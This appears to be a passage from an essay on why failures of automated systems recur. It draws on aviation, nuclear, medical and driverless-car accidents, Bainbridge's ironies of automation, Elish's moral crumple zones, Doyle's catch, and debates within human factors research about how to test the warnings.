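How much this matters depends on whether the failures come from a few common situations or many rare ones. Suppose an automated system fails on 2 per cent of its trips. One common situation causes half of the failures, and 1,000 rare situations, each arising once in 100,000 trips, cause the other half. Correcting the common situation reduces the failure rate to 1 per cent. Correcting 100 of the rare ones then reduces it only to 0.9 per cent. If ten common situations had caused all the failures, ten corrections would have eliminated them.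 The first correction brings a clear improvement in either case, so engineers cannot tell from it how much work remains.

*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes three landing accidents in which pilots left the airspeed to the autothrottle and did not notice that the speed was wrong. In 1984 a DC-10 landed about 30 knots too fast in New York and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines plane crashed near Amsterdam. In 2013 a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too slowly and hit the edge of the runway, killing three people. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in New York but worked as designed in San Francisco, so repairing the New York fault would not have prevented the San Francisco crash. In San Francisco, the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed after a pilot reduced the thrust by hand, and the crew did not know it could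 do this.

Strauch, who worked for the NTSB, considers such repetition rare in an industry that studies its accidents closely, and sees it as a sign of failures at several levels. The three accidents are strikingly similar, but airliners made several hundred million landings between 1984 and 2013. Three such accidents among that many landings might also occur if most corrections worked.

Some remedies create new problems. Following Bainbridge, Hollnagel and Dekker define an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse, and they find ironies in training, procedures and design as well as in automation. Alarms are another example. When an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. According to Strauch, the controllers thought the alarms indicated a gap in the flow, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills.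 They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out of the break. They did not learn of the rupture for 17 hours, and the company spent more than $1 billion on the clean-up.

Skilled users can also hide a poor design from the people who could improve it. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods of anaesthetists who had received a new monitoring system for heart surgery. To track rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff worked through a long set-up procedure before each operation, and they called the display it produced the "normal" screen. Anyone who visited during surgery would have seen the monitor working properly. Workarounds like this leave no accident to investigate, so a mismatch can last for years without the designers hearing of it. But workarounds do not explain why companies take no action on faults they know about, as happened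 with the unreliable altimeters at Boeing and Turkish Airlines.

### Who takes the blame

A narrow definition of the automation also affects who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

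Certification can produce this result without anyone intending it. As Elish explains, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Suppose the rule requires three seconds and some pilots need five. An autopilot that allows three seconds meets the rule, so if one of those pilots loses control, only the pilot counts as having failed. No certificate covers the autopilot and the pilot together. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much the automation flies it.

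Elish's main historical case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission recommended better control rooms, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the operators turned off the pumps.

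Hindsight has a similar effect on accident reports, because the crew usually did miss a way to avoid the crash. Suppose 95 crews out of 100 respond correctly to a certain fault and the other five crash. After each crash, an investigator can truthfully report that the crew could have saved the aircraft, but the designer needs to know that five crews in 100 will not. Investigators can look for this information, as the BEA did when it studied 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed after the Air France accident, but a report on a single crash rarely contains it.

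Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If the operator typed certain commands quickly, a software error could make the screen show that the machine had not delivered the dose, so the operator gave it again. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the accidents became widely known, and that the operators could not have seen the problem.

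Two driverless-car accidents offer a rough comparison. Within days of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging it, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Cruise's taxi had no operator on board when it dragged a pedestrian, and the company lost its permits and eventually its business. The cases also differ in other ways: Uber's operator had been looking at her phone, and Cruise had not told regulators plainly what happened. Uber corrected its software even though its operator took most of the legal blame, so Elish's idea explains how people assign responsibility after an accident better than it explains why accidents recur.

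### Immediate costs and distant risks

A company may know about a risk and still have reasons not to fix it. Suppose an extra safety check costs $10 million. Without it, there is a 2 per cent chance that the product will cause an accident costing $1 billion during its 30 years of use. The check saves $20 million on average, so it is worth buying. But a manager who expects to stay for three years faces only about a tenth of that risk, or $2 million, and has to pay the $10 million now.

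Strauch sees this problem in airline training, which costs money but earns no revenue, so airlines have little reason to provide more than the regulations require. In 2013 the FAA reviewed cockpit automation and found that many pilots taught themselves to use it during ordinary flights.

*Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the field against its critics, blames spectacular failures more on weak American regulation than on human factors research. Regulation can help by forcing a company to pay now for protection against a later accident. But airliners are among the most heavily regulated machines in the world, and the FAA still certified the 737 MAX. A regulator also needs to know which assumption to question.

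### Doyle's catch

Even a careful company can mislead itself with a successful demonstration. Alderson and Doyle (2010) observe in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that simulation and rapid prototyping have made it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything "provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". A system needs far more robustness in the real world than in such a demonstration. In 2016 Woods named this problem Doyle's catch, after the control theorist whose 1978 example showed how little margin for error an optimal controller may have.

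Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. The person who arranges a demonstration usually also chooses that set. For the heater, the property might be a room temperature within 1 degree of the target, and the disturbances might be any outdoor temperature from −10 to 15 °C. A heater can meet that standard and still overheat the room when its sensor falls out of the window, because the set does not include a falling sensor.

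More demonstrations help less than one might expect. A system that fails on 3 per cent of trips has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 trips without a failure, so 100 successes in a row are good evidence only against failure rates above about 3 per cent. At that rate, a taxi company that makes 10,000 trips a day could have 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the 100 trips are a random sample of real ones, which trips made only on dry roads in daylight are not.

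Alderson and Doyle argue that making a system work under ideal conditions takes only a small part of the complexity needed to make it robust. The rest deals with disturbances and faulty components, but it can also introduce new weaknesses. They call redundancy "a limited and blunt tool" and mention Ariane 5's backup computer. Engineers may respond to each new weakness by adding another layer of protection, which has weaknesses of its own. Alderson and Doyle call this a complexity spiral.

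Successful demonstrations are real, so Doyle's catch helps to explain why people become optimistic again with each new technology. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, a set of slides about 35 years of studying automation, sums up this optimism with a line from 1984: "A little more technology will be enough, this time". Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, also argue that myths about autonomy do further damage as they spread, but Woods co-wrote that article, so it is not independent support. Doyle's catch does not imply that a new system is fragile, since good and bad systems can both give good demonstrations. Robotaxi companies have to use crash rates from ordinary streets to determine whether their systems are fragile.

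### Many citations, little change

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a test of whether a warning can be widely known and still have little effect. Strauch reports that Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing the paper by early November 2016, compared with 564 for the 1980 article by Earl Wiener and Curry and 488 for Norman's paper on feedback. Bainbridge's paper gained ten new citations in one two-week period, a pace of about 260 a year. That is nearly five times the paper's average since 1983, although researchers also published far more papers by then.

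Strauch nevertheless concludes that the problems Bainbridge described remain unsolved. The San Francisco crash is his clearest evidence. Bainbridge had recommended that operators regularly control the process by hand. Thirty years later, the airline involved told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators decide how pilots fly, not the researchers who cite these papers, and they may have good reasons to prefer the autopilot on an ordinary day.

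Other specialists are also disappointed. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that people had made little progress on dividing work between humans and computers, a problem recognised more than 60 years earlier. *Ergonomics & Human factors* (de Winter and Eisma, 2024) reports a later survey in which 18 human factors specialists rated their field's impact on the world at an average of 4.95 out of 10. Its authors think even that figure may be too high, because the specialists were judging their own work, and say that developers of automation largely ignore the field's research.

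Citation counts cannot settle this, because engineers can use an idea without citing anyone. Strauch sees Bainbridge's influence in American guidance on automated vehicles, which says that a vehicle must accurately convey its intentions and performance to the driver. He does not show that the regulators got the idea from her.

Machine-learning researchers seem to have discovered the problem largely on their own. Their theory usually assumes that training data and later inputs come from the same source, so it was natural to ask what happens when they do not. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed one such case, covariate shift, as a statistical problem in 2000. Computer scientists who cite Norbert Wiener often quote his sentence about the purpose put into the machine, as Stuart Russell does in *Human Compatible* (2019), so they take up his warning about goals more than his remarks on wrong models.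 Policy researchers have made more direct use of the cockpit studies. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, for example, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing to draw lessons about people who rely too heavily on AI.

A count of citations between the two fields would be better evidence than these examples. If the examples are typical, though, they give the warning some support, because researchers who reach the same conclusion from different assumptions are less likely to be repeating a fashionable idea. But a researcher who discovers the problem independently, through statistics, may never come across what cockpit researchers had learned about feedback and takeovers.

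### The sceptics

Hancock (2019), in *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles*, warned about the likely problems with driverless cars. Joost de Winter, of Delft University of Technology, replied that such warnings focus on the accidents that automation causes and neglect those it prevents. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, mostly after human errors, and automatic emergency braking already prevents some crashes. Suppose automation prevented 400 of every 1,000 deaths and caused 50 new ones. Even if all 50 involved literal-minded mistakes, deaths would still fall from 1,000 to 650.

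De Winter also questioned the common claim that people are poor monitors, pointing out that the best-known experiments used signals that were very hard to notice. In a 1963 study by Michel Loeb and John Binford, people spent up to 100 minutes listening for a slightly louder hiss. They missed about 70 per cent of the signals when the hiss was 0.6 decibels louder, but only about 1 per cent when it was 2.1 decibels louder. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody can monitor anything for long. It also supports the argument for better feedback, because automation acting on a wrong model often gives people no clear signal.

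In 2024, De Winter and Eisma went further and described what they call a cynical view, in which researchers wait for each new technology, warn that decades of studies have shown its dangers, and apply for a grant. This could explain why the warnings continue whether or not they are right. However, a warning can be true even if researchers benefit from giving it, and investigators with no grant to win have described many of the same problems in accident reports.

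De Winter and Eisma's criticism of the experiments is stronger. Hundreds of simulator studies have tested drivers whose car requests a takeover, typically five to seven seconds before a collision. Researchers have rarely studied what De Winter and Eisma call silent takeovers, in which the driver must act before the car has detected any trouble. A car that requests a takeover has already detected that something is wrong, so most of these experiments cover the easier case and leave out literal-minded automation.

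De Winter and Eisma are less careful with their own evidence. They write that sales of Teslas and other cars with automated driving systems keep rising "with no indication of a significant increase in fatal accidents". *Human factors and ergonomics* objects that this ignores safety recalls. In December 2023, for instance, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers were paying attention. Measuring safety would require crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads, with and without the automation, rather than sales or recalls.

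The two sides are closer than this exchange implies. De Winter and his former opponent wrote a defence of their field, *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (de Winter and Hancock, 2021). In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) listed six pitfalls of automation, including loss of skill and loss of awareness, but disagreed about the remedy. One author wanted the driver and the car to steer together through forces on the wheel, while another preferred to have either the driver or the car in control at a time. They agreed that shared steering works better in moderately complex surroundings and separate control in simple ones.

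### Folk models

An earlier dispute raises a more basic problem for the warning. In 2004 Dekker and Hollnagel criticised popular human factors terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" as folk models, meaning everyday ideas in scientific language. They argued that such terms relabel a problem without explaining it, that no evidence can refute them and that people apply them too widely. For example, saying that a pilot flew into a mountain because he lost situation awareness may explain no more than saying that he did not notice it.

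Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers could measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and distinguish them from performance. For example, a pilot close to overload can still fly well, and a measure of workload may reveal the overload risk before the flying gets worse. De Winter and Eisma side more with the critics. They note that different measures of workload agree only weakly, and that situation awareness scores are only moderately related to task performance. A moderate relation is still useful, but it does not justify treating a low score as the cause of an accident.

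The same three criticisms apply to literal-minded automation, although Dekker and Hollnagel helped to develop or promote the term's present definition. Like the wrong process models in Leveson's theory, the label explains little after an accident. It is more than a folk model only if engineers use it before an accident to look for false assumptions.

### Accident rates

Accident rates have fallen as automation has spread, which is not what we would expect if automation were making flying more dangerous. Strauch writes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983. At that rate, there would have been about 20 between the start of 2009 and mid-2017. Only two passenger airliners had fatal accidents there in that period, even though airlines carried far more people than in 1983. (In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over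 Washington, killing 67 people.) Elish also acknowledges that highly automated systems have made air travel much safer overall.

Airbus publishes accident statistics that divide jets into four generations, each with a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. The third, from the early 1980s, introduced electronic displays and flight management systems. The fourth, from 1988, added computers that prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, and automation is only one of the differences between generations. Newer jets also have better engines and often fly for airlines with more money for training and maintenance. The 737 MAX, a recent design, still had two fatal crashes in roughly its first half million flights, many times the usual rate for modern jets.

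The type of automation matters too. Strauch credits much of the improvement to systems that warn pilots about nearby mountains, storms and other aircraft. These systems mostly leave the action to the pilots. But the limits built into fourth-generation jets do take control from the pilot, and those jets have the best safety record. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that automation is more dangerous when it has more control.

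Warnings still matter when accident rates fall, because total harm also depends on how much people use a technology. If an automated system becomes ten times safer per trip while the number of trips grows a hundredfold, the number of accidents rises tenfold. This has not happened with American airlines, but it could happen with a newer technology that spreads quickly.

### A forecast that could fail

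The most general form of the warning cannot be wrong, because there are limits to what any machine checks. No accident record could refute it, and it doesn't help an engineer judge how much to worry.

Dekker and Woods make the stronger claim that incidents will continue until companies treat misbehaving automation as a major risk in its own right. The claim is substantive, but they don't say how often incidents will happen or by when. A single accident would therefore seem to confirm it, and a supporter could attribute ten years without one to luck.

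Narrower predictions have done better. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who takes over from automation may set the process into oscillation. Strauch finds a close match in an accident on a cruise ship whose captains had entered the wrong sea conditions into its automatic navigation system. The ship began to wander, and when alarms sounded, the captains raised the limit on how far the system could turn the rudder. They later left the bridge. The second mate, who knew nothing of these settings, took manual control and made the swings larger. The ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge's prediction could have been proved wrong, which counts in its favour. But Strauch chose the case because it matched, so it does not show how often operators make this mistake.

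A fair test would need a rule for classifying incidents. Two investigators could separately judge whether the action was appropriate given the machine's recorded model of the world, whether that model was wrong, and whether the machine had detected the error. If they often disagreed, the category would be too vague to support a forecast.

The two sides could then predict different numbers. If a fleet has ten serious incidents a year from kinds of mismatch nobody had seen before, someone who thinks the supply of such mismatches is almost endless would expect about 30 more over the next three years. Someone who thinks each year's corrections will halve the number would expect about nine. If the fleet's mileage stays the same and the incidents are independent, 18 is a reasonable dividing line, because the count would fall on the wrong side less than 1 per cent of the time, whichever forecast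 was right.

Researchers could test the claim about silent automation sooner. They could give the same false sensor reading to two randomly chosen groups of pilots in a simulator, and show only one group what the automation was measuring and doing. If the display did not help that group intervene in time, an important part of the warning would be wrong, at least for that kind of fault.

A precise forecast does not always change a decision. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed about three months later.
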